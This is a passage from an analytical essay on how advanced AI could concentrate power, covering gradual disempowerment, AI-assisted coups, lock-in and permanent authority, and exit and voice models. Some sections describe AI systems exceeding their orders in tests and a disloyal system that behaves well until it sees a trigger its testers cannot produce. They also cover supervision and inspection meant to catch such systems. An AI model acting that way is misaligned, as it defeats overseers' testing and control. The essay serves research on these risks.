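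Companies that let AI make decisions would tend to beat those that insisted on human oversight. In the United States, workers' share of income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so people there mostly make things for other people. If AI did the work, less of the income would go to workers. They would then have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. The supply of skilled people might shrink even before AI could fully replace them, because few people would spend six years training for a job that they expected AI to take over in five.

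Kulveit and colleagues define culture to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, and a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them. This placed a weak limit on harmful ideas. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without being any good for people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture also shapes what people want, which makes it harder to say whether a given change serves them. This part of the argument seems more speculative than the part about wages.

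Governments would have their own reasons to replace people. AI officials could be cheaper and faster, and a state that kept humans in charge of its defence might fear falling behind its rivals. As AI companies paid more of the taxes, governments would depend less on their citizens' skills and goodwill. Politicians would ask AI systems how to write laws and what existing laws meant. In a mild version of the outcome, crime is low, services are excellent and elections take place on schedule but have little effect on what the government does. In the severe version, people can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

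Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and voters can influence one another in harmful ways as well as corrective ones. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. They also describe how a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the ten towns tax the machines and pay every resident an allowance. Nobody goes hungry, and the baker may be better off than ever. But she now receives money from the towns instead of paying them taxes, so whoever controls the allowance has leverage over her. The allowance may still be the best policy available, but it protects her income without restoring her power.

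*How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers gradual disempowerment as an objection to its own proposals on AI and legal liability, is more optimistic about politics. It holds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is plausible early on, while voters still staff the courts and the police and can expect somebody to enforce the laws they pass. Later, a vote may resemble the mayors' charter right to reverse a fine, which has no effect if the system ignores them. Much therefore depends on whether voters act early, when they may see little reason to. Kulveit and colleagues support their account mainly with historical analogies and economic reasoning, which make the mechanism believable but don't establish how fast it would work or whether ordinary politics would interrupt it.

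Drift doesn't necessarily end in a digital authority. Power could be scattered among thousands of AI-run companies and offices, with nobody in command, even after people had lost all influence over them.

### Where the two routes meet

The sociologist Michael Mann divides social power into four sources. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe, economic power from controlling what they need to live, military power from organised force, and political power from running the institutions of a state. Someone can have a lot of one and little of the others. For example, a senior police official may be unable to get rich or famous, and a singer with millions of admirers has no military power.

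This separation protects the governed without anyone having to design it. If the valley's police chief wanted to rule, he would need money from the merchants and at least silence from the newspapers. Either group might refuse or ask for something in return. But people who hold one source of power can also trade it for another, as when a merchant pays for a mayor's campaign.

A coup starts with military or political power and uses it to take the rest, while drift would probably start with economic and ideological power, as AI took over jobs and much of what people read and watch. Each could easily make the other more likely. Suppose the company that maintains the valley's system comes to pay most of the taxes the towns collect. The mayors hesitate to refuse it anything, so they award it the contract for automated patrols. Although the contract is a routine purchase, it gives two of the company's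 executives the means to seize the valley in an afternoon.

Stead and Hobbs distinguish the loss of a leader's "ruling coalition", the generals and officials who could turn against him, from "human redundancy", the loss of everyone else's bargaining power. Svolik's figures suggest that the ruling coalition has been the more immediate threat to dictators. Ordinary people's work probably had a slower effect, by giving rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI removed only the need for a coalition, a ruler would be safer from his generals but would still need a productive population. If he needed neither, neglecting people would do him much less harm.

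### Whether AI staff would be loyal

Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials would not build rival power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction if somebody successfully controlled them. That condition matters a great deal. Suppose the directors test a new version of the valley's system and find that it sometimes does things they never authorised. This should worry them, because an AI that exceeds its orders in a test might also do so when it runs the patrols.

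The possibility that an AI system might stray beyond its authority should not reassure the governed very much. An officer who refuses to fire on a crowd does so because he thinks the order is wrong, or because his cousin is in the crowd. An AI system that disobeys for some unrelated reason could do anything, including something worse than it was told to do.

80,000 Hours suggests that people may hesitate to use AI to seize power if they fear it will turn on them. Plotters would have to trust the AI more than most users do, because they couldn't employ many people to supervise it and still keep the plot secret. But someone who expects a rival to try first, or who expects to go to prison otherwise, may accept a risk that someone under less pressure would refuse. Better alignment would weaken the deterrent by making AI more reliable for plotters too, unless engineers also trained it to refuse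 unlawful orders from anyone.

Copies of a single model would also behave much more alike than people do. In the earlier example, 100 officers each had a 2% chance of refusing, which left an 87% chance that at least one would refuse. If 100 patrol cars ran the same model and received the same order, they might all refuse or all obey. With the same 2% chance of refusal, the plotter would then succeed 98% of the time. Using different models in different cars would restore some variety, but only if their makers had not copied one another's methods or mistakes.

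### Whether rivals would check one another

80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that no one would get far enough ahead in AI to concentrate power this way. Several developers and several states compete at the frontier. If a company tried to take over a government, other companies could offer the government equally capable AI for its defence. AI may not speed up AI research very much, in which case no developer could keep a large lead, and competition might give many people access to capable AI. The people who hold power today, including voters, the press and politicians, also have strong reasons to defend it if they can see what is happening.

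This is a good objection to the idea that one group will inevitably take everything. The computing figures for late 2025 partly support it, because no leading developer was far ahead of all the others. It is a weaker objection to drift, because competition is one cause of drift. A company that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state may automate its army because its neighbour has.

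Foreign intervention has rarely removed dictators either, ending only 16 of the 303 cases in Svolik's data. That count understates what rival states can do, because it leaves out dictators whom foreign pressure moderated without removing. Stead and Hobbs note that competition from other countries has often led to changes of leadership, but warn that a lead in AI that kept growing might end that pressure too.

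It also matters what the rivals compete for. Suppose two companies each run five towns in a valley, and each watches the other closely enough to stop it from taking all ten. If both need bakers, they have a reason to offer a baker fair courts and low fees, provided she can move between their towns. If neither needs bakers, each may be willing to let her leave for the other's towns rather than offer her better terms.

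## How an authority could make itself permanent

If neither company in the valley needs bakers, the baker may have to hope that the companies' rule ends. Rulers have always died, quarrelled, lost wars or left power to heirs with different ideas, so people who couldn't remove a ruler could at least hope their children would live under a better one. Several writers argue that advanced AI could make this hope unrealistic. Nobody has ever ruled permanently, so their argument relies on engineering, simple models and guesses about what rulers would want.

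### Lock-in, stability and entrenchment

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines *lock-in* as an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely than before, and applies the definition to particular features of the future, such as who rules. Suppose the valley's rulers in the distant future might be the directors' chosen heirs, the mayors' successors or a neighbouring state. If the directors switch on a system that leaves only their heirs with more than a trivial chance of ruling, lock-in happens on the day they switch it on.

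The baker could become much surer about the future by finding the directors' secret plans, even though nothing in the valley had changed. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore consider the uncertainty of an imagined observer rather than hers. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict chance events such as the weather.

An institution is *stable* if it will very probably last for a very long time. Lock-in doesn't require that kind of stability. Human extinction counts as lock-in, for example, and so might a rule that two families alternate in power forever, because it would permanently exclude everyone else even though the rulers kept changing.

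*Entrenchment* means steps that people in power take to make their own removal less likely. The directors entrench themselves when they replace police officers with obedient patrol cars, but an invasion could still end their rule, so the distant future might be nearly as open as before. If they instead built a system that upholds free elections forever and then retired, they would lock in elections without entrenching themselves. Finnveden and his co-authors think some stability of this kind could be good, and perhaps necessary to prevent someone else from locking in something worse.

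The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he dislikes the word. It suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas a dictator with complete control could free everyone tomorrow. He can change course and simply never does. MacAskill prefers *persistent path-dependence*, which covers any effect that

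- could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently,
- will probably last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and
- changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

The philosopher Toby Ord earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on whose options we count, which is hard to settle if the rulers have created beings that don't want change. They also admit a weakness in their own definition, which doesn't distinguish a society frozen by a rash decision from a thoughtful one that remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to do so.

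### Why dictatorships have ended

Writing on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan described a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it. If it has free neighbours, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, but what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the regime. Caplan argued elsewhere that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. He therefore saw the two main dangers as technology that helps to solve the succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would have no free neighbours.

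How much succession matters is disputed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if dictators did not age. That seems plausible because many dictators lose power in coups. But Caplan's claim is about changes in ideology, so both could be right. It may be fairly uncommon for dictators to die in office, but a surviving regime may still be most likely to change course when one does.

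MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If the copies had stayed loyal to one another, he would have needed no successor, and no insider would have wanted a coup.

Finnveden and his co-authors point out that digital copies of a ruler such as Stalin might not have stayed loyal, because people's goals are partly selfish and each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. They also expect newly designed AI to arrive before digital copies of human brains, and to give its makers more control over its goals. Medicine might also let rulers live much longer in their own bodies. MacAskill adds that a long life would give them more reason to hold on to power, because they would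 have longer to enjoy it.

### Storing values without loss

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that AGI would let an institution store complex values without losing any detail, keep pursuing them faithfully, and, if it already dominated the world, fend off almost anything that might disrupt it.

Writing preserves a person's words but few of the thoughts behind them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed a ruler's wishes with him at length, including the awkward cases, might be able to answer such questions long after his death. People could also copy the system exactly, because it would be a digital file.

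Files can decay, but extra copies protect against this. Suppose the directors keep three copies of their system, and once a day a machine compares them bit by bit (a bit is a single 0 or 1). If one copy disagrees with the other two, the machine corrects it. Let *p* be the chance that a given bit in one copy flips during the day, and suppose that errors in different copies are independent. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies have an error in the same place, and the chance of that is

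3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If *p* is one in a million, the vote gets a given bit wrong about 3 times in a trillion. Such errors can still add up over the many bits in a large file and the many days in a million years. The table assumes a file of a billion bits and a comparison that never fails.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per day | Expected wrong votes in a million years |
|---|---|---|
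| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.1 million |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | about 0.00001 |

Three copies would leave roughly one bit in a thousand wrong, but seven would almost certainly preserve the whole file. Each extra pair of copies adds little to the cost of storage and makes errors far rarer. Finnveden and his co-authors note that existing error-correcting codes work better than plain copying, so the cost could be lower.

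The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If they are all in one building, one meteor could destroy them all, and adding copies there wouldn't reduce that risk. Let *q* be the daily chance of a fault that ruins every copy. The total chance of failure is then about q + 3p². If *q* is one in a billion, failure is more than 300 times as likely as the three-copy formula suggests, and the chance of at least one such disaster over a million years is about 31%.

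Finnveden and his co-authors propose spreading the copies around the world, and eventually through space, and replacing any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy them all. Distance gives less protection against a faulty software update that reaches every site on the same day, so a careful ruler would also keep some copies that nobody updates.

### Keeping the system faithful

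A perfect record of the directors' wishes is useful only if people or AI systems act on it. Human officials have their own ambitions, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its designers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors accept this, but think the problem would be easier to solve for an authority that already dominated the world. Such an authority could manage with AI of about human ability and tolerate small departures from the original goal. It could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could ban any AI that might outcompete its own.

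Even a faithful system's values might drift, because it would have to keep learning about new machines, new crimes and new ways of living. People's values sometimes shift when they learn things, and an AI's might too if they were mixed up with the rest of its knowledge. Error correction protects against faulty storage, so it can't prevent this drift, which can happen even when every computer works perfectly.

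Suppose the directors ordered that patrols may enter a house only in an emergency. A century later, there are scanners that can see through walls, and the system must decide whether a scan counts as entering. The version in daily use judges that it doesn't, but that version has learned a great deal and may have drifted from the original. The institution could therefore start the original version from storage and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the question. It might start nine copies and give each one the facts in a different order, so that the answer doesn't depend on how the facts are presented. The copies could discuss the case and then vote. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

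If each of the nine copies had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong less than once in a thousand cases. But the copies run the same model, so they may all go wrong together, as patrol cars that share a model may. Presenting the facts differently makes a shared failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

For routine work, the institution could frequently reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version. Some jobs, such as research, require a system to remember what it did last month. Less experienced copies could supervise the systems doing those jobs. The copies might not understand every step, but they could still block anything that looked catastrophic. The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies, and perhaps inspect their internal calculations for signs of disloyalty.

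A disloyal system might pass its tests by behaving well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and his co-authors think supervision and inspection could cover much of this gap in testing. They consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain about this part. They know of no credible reason total stability would be impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

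### Fending off disruption

The remaining claim starts from a very large assumption, that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create such an institution, and then ask whether anything could dislodge it.

Natural disasters probably could not end an authority run by AI. Ord puts the risk that one will destroy civilisation or humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters. An institution run by AI should do much better, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

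If the institution had more loyal AI systems than there were people, it could assign one to watch each person, which would make a rebellion hard to organise. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell a hundredfold, the yearly cost would be $880. Finnveden and his co-authors think that far less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building a rival force or weapons that could destroy the institution everywhere. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a flaw in a highly centralised system might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would avoid.

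To keep power permanently, the institution might also have to stop even peaceful emigrants from leaving. A group that settled in space beyond its control could grow for centuries and return as a rival. Finnveden and his co-authors note that this danger would probably disappear if the institution already controlled every place that emigrants could reach. It could then let people travel, because they would still be under its rule wherever they settled.

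An authority could become permanent without ruling the whole world. Strategists call a situation *defence-dominant* when territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches created such periods in the past, but new weapons always ended them. MacAskill thinks space might favour defenders permanently, in which case several powers could each keep their territory for ever. Much would then depend on who settled space first. If settlers could keep whatever they claimed, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would gain most, while an auction of territory would favour the richest.

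He thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Nobody knows whether distant settlements would be easy to defend. If they were, fugitives who settled somewhere first would be protected too. An authority would therefore have the most reason to control departures early, before anyone else had a defensible home.

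Such an authority would still face limits. An alien civilisation might be stronger, and usable energy will eventually run out. Finnveden and his co-authors expect any contact with aliens to be billions of years away.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to find ways of securing the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Their rule could become irreversible long before anyone had the means to rule for ever.

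He doesn't give failure rates, but much depends on them. Both versions in the table start with a 10% chance that the rulers fall during the first ten years. The risk then stays at 10% per decade in one version and halves each decade in the other.

| Periods completed | Total years of rule | Survival if the risk stays at 10% | Survival if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
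| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | about 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |

Rulers who face the same risk of losing power in every period eventually fall. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. The risks after the tenth period add up to only about 0.02%, so rulers who survive the early periods are almost certain to stay.

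Even the constant-risk version favours the rulers more than it appears to, because each period is twice as long as the one before but no more dangerous. This gives them a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. If they instead faced a 10% risk of losing power in every decade, their chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. The result therefore depends heavily on whether rulers who stay secure for one period can really secure a longer one next.

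An authority might become more stable over time. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that engineers would learn from experience how to build more stable AI, and that once a government had paid for the basic machinery of control, extending its life might be cheap. Rulers might also seek this stability for ordinary reasons. If AI packed decades of upheaval into a single year, leaders who only wanted to hold power for their own lifetimes would need a far more stable society than any that exists today. But a hidden flaw in the system might remain as dangerous as it was at the start.

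### Interpretation, decay and rivals

The scanner example shows why even a perfectly preserved instruction can be ambiguous. If the original copies give different answers depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, there may be no fact about what the directors would have wanted. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that the institution can pick a safe though imperfect answer and keep its systems away from the question in future. The resulting policy could still bind the governed for ever, even though the directors might not recognise it as their own.

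A clever but mistaken argument is more dangerous if it persuades every copy of an institution's AI. An institution that feared this enough could stop its AI from doing philosophy, and might also ban new technology. But it would have to recognise the dangerous ideas in advance or ban many harmless ones. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without any further progress. But if it stagnated too early, it might be unable to leave before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

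Large systems also tend to break down eventually, but an authority could last so long that the difference from permanence would hardly matter to the people living under it. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, it would last about a million years on average, or about 40,000 human generations.

The authority could also split into factions, because offices in different places would learn different things and might come to interpret the same goal differently. A central interpreter could settle disputes, but it would create a single point of failure, and colonies many light years apart couldn't consult it in time. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having back-up interpreters and agreeing in advance on procedures for settling differences when distant colonies meet. These seem workable while both colonies remain loyal to the original goal, but they offer less protection if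 one has already drifted from it.

If nobody learns to control advanced AI, rulers can't use it to make their values permanent. But Finnveden and his co-authors think AI systems with unintended goals would probably rule instead.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks conflict between societies may be the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he accepts that technology could greatly reduce the effects of death, generational change, disorder and natural events. But he says a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside. Such attacks might end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements proved easy to defend.

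Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. Unending competition might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except work and fight for resources, which would also be predictable. Or the future might stay open, perhaps because people deliberately protected its variety. He calls lock-in a serious possibility but says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning, and he lists it among the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history.

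He also argues that an open society has to avoid lock-in every year, whereas a society that wants lock-in may need to succeed only once. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% every year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 63%. This is a good reason not to dismiss small annual risks, but the annual chance doesn't have to stay constant. An open society could use some of the same technology to make itself harder to capture.

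### Stable totalitarianism

The worst outcome in this literature is *stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. This is much narrower than a permanent digital authority, which might leave most of people's lives alone. MacAskill suggests that a permanent dictator might not need totalitarian methods if he could design people to approve of him.

According to 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian regime would have to take three steps to become permanent. It would have to emerge, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against rivals, rebels and gradual change. Such regimes have emerged, but none has come close to completing the other two steps. The Nazis ruled Germany for only 12 years, and the Kim dynasty has lasted for more than 75, but only in North Korea.

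*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is, and it allows that hardly anyone might choose to build an institution they could never change. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%, in what it describes as a highly simplified calculation. It assumes that a ruler who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself would have about a 5% chance of success. The figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it doesn't show that resistance is unnecessary.

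Caplan's estimate on Econlib (2008) is also 5%, but it is for a different outcome, that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He made the estimate long before today's AI systems existed. He acknowledged that it involved guesswork, and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-run future could be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. His estimate is broader than the others because it covers good and mediocre outcomes as well as tyranny, so it is little help in judging how likely any particular dictatorship is. None of these figures comes from a record of similar cases, so they are useful mainly for seeing how seriously each writer takes the problem.

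Caplan worries most that well-meaning countries with exaggerated fears of other disasters might unite under one government, which a totalitarian movement could later capture. 80,000 Hours sees the same danger, but adds that the world may need strong international institutions to control the most destructive technologies. It says it doesn't know how to balance that need against the danger.

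## What the ability to leave does for those who stay

If an authority could last forever, the baker could not count on outliving it, but she might still be able to leave. Leaving would *rescue* her, because the authority could no longer fine her. The possibility that people might leave could also *discipline* the authority, which might treat everyone better to keep them. The baker's neighbours who can't or don't want to leave benefit only from the discipline, which depends on whether the authority minds losing anyone.

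### Hirschman's argument

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted leaving a firm, organisation or state that is getting worse (exit) with speaking up to change it (voice). He thought economists had paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit.

Exit and voice can each lead to improvement, but exit can also undermine voice. One of Hirschman's starting points was the Nigerian railways. As Lowenstein (2025) recounts in a newspaper column, their poor service never produced a clamour for reform, because the most dissatisfied freight customers switched to private lorries. Their departure didn't improve the trains. Hirschman saw the same danger wherever an organisation loses its most valuable members. Yet he also held that a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave. The possibility of exit may therefore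 make complaints both rarer and more effective.

Hirschman turned to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families left a chief who demanded too much or handled food shortages badly, and joined a band that seemed better run. Hirschman inferred that bands losing members probably tried to improve, since otherwise the best-run band would eventually have absorbed the rest. But he found little direct evidence of this in the anthropologists' accounts.

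Eighteenth-century European writers hoped that exit would restrain kings. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad without a trace. Rulers could no longer seize that wealth at will, so they had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Turgot expected emigration to America to have a similar effect on Europe's governments. Hirschman was less enthusiastic about modern capital flight. Rich people often move their money abroad to block a tax on their privileges or a reform that would help the poor. This pressure on the government serves their interests and may leave the people who stay worse off.

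### A game between the baker and the directors

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game. A state has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, much as the valley's directors might fine the baker. The citizen can leave, accept the loss, or protest, which reduces her payoff by *c*. If she protests, the state either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

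Leaving is worth *E* to her. Staying and accepting the loss is worth 0, so *E* is negative if she would be worse off elsewhere than at home without the money. The directors gain *L* from keeping her as a loyal subject, for example through her future taxes, her work or her political support. Everyone knows all these values.

| What happens | The baker gets | The directors get |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
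| She accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and they refund her | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, they ignore her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, they ignore her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. Once the directors have ignored the baker, whatever she lost by protesting is lost whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if *E* is above 0 and stays otherwise. Her exit is therefore credible when *E* is above 0, meaning that she would rather leave than stay and be ignored.

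The directors can work this out in advance. If they know she would stay, ignoring her gives them 1 + *L* and a refund gives them only *L*, so they ignore her however much they value her loyalty. If they know she would leave, ignoring her gives them 1 and a refund gives them *L*, so they refund her only if *L* is greater than 1. A protest therefore succeeds only if her threat to leave is credible and the directors value her loyalty more than what they took.

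The baker can work this out too, so she won't make a protest that she knows will fail. Protesting would only lower her payoff, by an assumed 0.2 in the table.

| The baker's position | E | L | If she protested, the directors would | What she does | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, with a credible exit | 0.3 | 1.5 | refund her (1.5 is better than 1) | protests | 0.8 |
| Not needed, with a credible exit | 0.3 | 0.1 | ignore her (1 is better than 0.1) | leaves | 0.3 |
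| Needed, without a credible exit | −0.5 | 1.5 | ignore her (2.5 is better than 1.5) | stays | 0 |

When the directors need her and she could leave, her threat to leave works and she never has to carry it out. When they don't need her, they would ignore any protest, so she leaves without spending the 0.2 on one. She recovers only part of her loss, since the fine cost her 1 and leaving gives her 0.3. When she has nowhere better to go, the directors value her just as much as in the first case, but they keep the money because they know she will stay.

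People with a very good exit may also leave when a protest would have worked. If the directors need the baker, but leaving is worth 0.9 to her and winning the protest only 0.8, she leaves. Clark, Golder and Golder think this helps explain why wealthy people under repressive governments often leave when they could have forced the government to back down. Those who stay then lose the people with the most leverage, as the Nigerian railways lost their most demanding customers.

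### Whom the threat protects

Directors who foresaw this would not fine a baker whom they needed and who could leave, because they would have to put up with her protest and then return the money. In an extended version of the game, where the state first decides whether to take anything, it takes nothing from people it needs who can leave. The threat of exit may therefore do the most good when there are no fines, protests or departures to observe. Silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. A harsh government whose people never protest may not need them, or it may need them badly and know that they can't leave.

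But *E* and *L* describe a particular person or group. The directors may refund the fine of the valley's only surgeon, because they need her and she could work anywhere, but keep the baker's. In an example from Clark, Golder and Golder, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 preyed on the general population but were responsive to industries whose skilled people could go elsewhere. The surgeon's threat to leave protects the baker only if the directors have to treat the two alike, perhaps because one rule on fines applies to everybody.

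Someone who can't leave may also be protected if the directors can't tell who would really go. Suppose they value each person's loyalty at 1.5, and a share *p* of complainers would leave if ignored. Refunding a complainer gives the directors 1.5, and ignoring one gives them 2.5 − 1.5*p* on average. If *p* is more than two thirds, they should refund every complainer, including those who are bluffing. Clark, Golder and Golder therefore advise people without a credible exit to avoid revealing it. This would be difficult under a digital authority that ran every bank account and read every message, because it might know who had savings or relatives beyond the mountains. It could then refund only the people whose threats were real.

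Affection for the valley can also leave the baker worse off. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, distinguishes loyalty that makes people reluctant to leave from loyalty that makes them more willing to fight for improvements. The first kind lowers *E*, which lets a ruler offer less, while the second makes protest less of a burden and may leave people better off.

### An authority that needs nobody

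If machines did the work for which rulers now need people, *L* might be close to zero for almost everyone in the valley. The directors would then ignore any protest and let the baker leave. Leaving would still help people who had somewhere better to live, but it would no longer restrain how the authority treated those who stayed. This is an inference from the model, which Clark, Golder and Golder built for ordinary governments. In his university lectures *Order & Violence*, Blattman draws a milder conclusion about existing states, that those funded by oil or foreign aid may be the least inclusive.

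The discipline would weaken long before *L* reached zero, because it depends on how *L* compares with the amount taken. If keeping the baker is worth 1,000 to the directors, they should refund a fine of 500 but not one of 2,000. If keeping her is worth only 10, her threat to leave protects her only from fines below 10.

The game exaggerates how suddenly this happens, because the directors must refund everything or nothing. Gehlbach's model lets the ruler choose any division between himself and his subjects. If the directors could make partial refunds in the baker's case, they could keep her by returning 0.3, which is what leaving is worth to her. They would do so if *L* were above 0.3. With *L* at 0.1 they would still let her leave, and as *L* fell towards zero they would make smaller offers to fewer people.

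*L* can come from more than work and taxes. Clark, Golder and Golder include legitimacy in it, and the directors might like being admired or ruling a crowded valley. They might also care about the townspeople for their own sake, which the game leaves out.

Another omission could matter more. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that a protest does the state the same harm whether or not it gives way, so the harm doesn't affect its decision. But a strike or a blockade can continue until the directors give way. Suppose ignoring the townspeople does the directors extra harm *d*. Even if nobody can leave, ignoring them now gives the directors 1 + *L* − *d*, while giving way still gives them *L*. They should give way if *d* is above 1, whatever *L* is. In this version of the game, people whom an authority doesn't need can still influence it if they can do it enough harm. The mayors might manage this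 if they still had a working off switch and enough reserves to use it. The baker, facing automated patrols, probably couldn't.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

In the 1950s, so many East Germans left illegally for West Germany that their government came to see emigration as a threat to the state. Leaving was unusually attractive because they automatically became West German citizens and kept their language. The East German government also needed them, so the simple game predicts that it would have treated them better to make them stay, but in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall instead.

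Hirschman compares this with Ireland, which lost about 15 people in every thousand each year between 1956 and 1961, mostly to Britain. Irish politicians responded with a national economic development plan. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether this was because of the plan or because Britain's economic troubles had made moving there less attractive. Rulers who need people can keep them by improving conditions or by stopping them from leaving. The simple game includes only the first option, because it treats *E* as fixed. But an authority that controlled the valley's roads and payments could lower *E* without building a wall.

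After 1961 most East Germans had no credible exit, and they rarely protested. Observers thought the regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens. One explanation, from the model, is that people with no credible exit have no reason to make the sacrifices a protest requires. But East Germans had other reasons not to protest. The violent suppression of an uprising in 1953 had shown how dangerous it was, and they had no independent institution like Poland's Catholic Church to help dissidents organise. The border was never completely closed, though, and at least 10,000 people a year still moved to West Germany, some with the regime's encouragement.

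In 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Crowds of those who remained filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, though they should have become even quieter if exit simply drained voice. The ruling party eventually opened the Wall, and in December it began talks with the opposition that soon led to an agreement on free elections. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, revisited these events because flight and protest, until then mostly alternatives, had together brought down the regime.

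Clark, Golder and Golder argue that the open border gave East Germans a credible exit, and that the party's retreat showed how much it had depended on them. This fits their model well, but protest had also become safer, because the Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary earlier that year and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly supported reform. Gehlbach considers this the most obvious explanation, since in his model a better exit on its own makes people less likely to organise. According to Gehlbach, Hirschman saw the state's failure to stop the flight as a sign that its authority was declining generally, and the flight may also have shown East Germans that many of their neighbours were as unhappy as they were. All this happened within a few months, so we can't tell from this case how much each cause contributed.

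Those who wanted to leave and those who wanted reform were often at odds. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, and others answered, "We're staying here." Activists Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 told him the slogan had several meanings, including "You won't get rid of us."

Departures helped the protesters only up to a point. Gehlbach cites a study by Pfaff and Kim comparing East German localities, which found that emigration was associated with more protest where few people had left and less where many had. Too few people may have remained in those places to organise anything.

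One member of the East German leadership called the exodus "tormenting". An authority run by machines would have no such reason to care about people leaving. Those who stayed could still learn from the departures how unhappy their neighbours were, but they would need some way to make the authority worse off if it ignored them.

### Letting critics go

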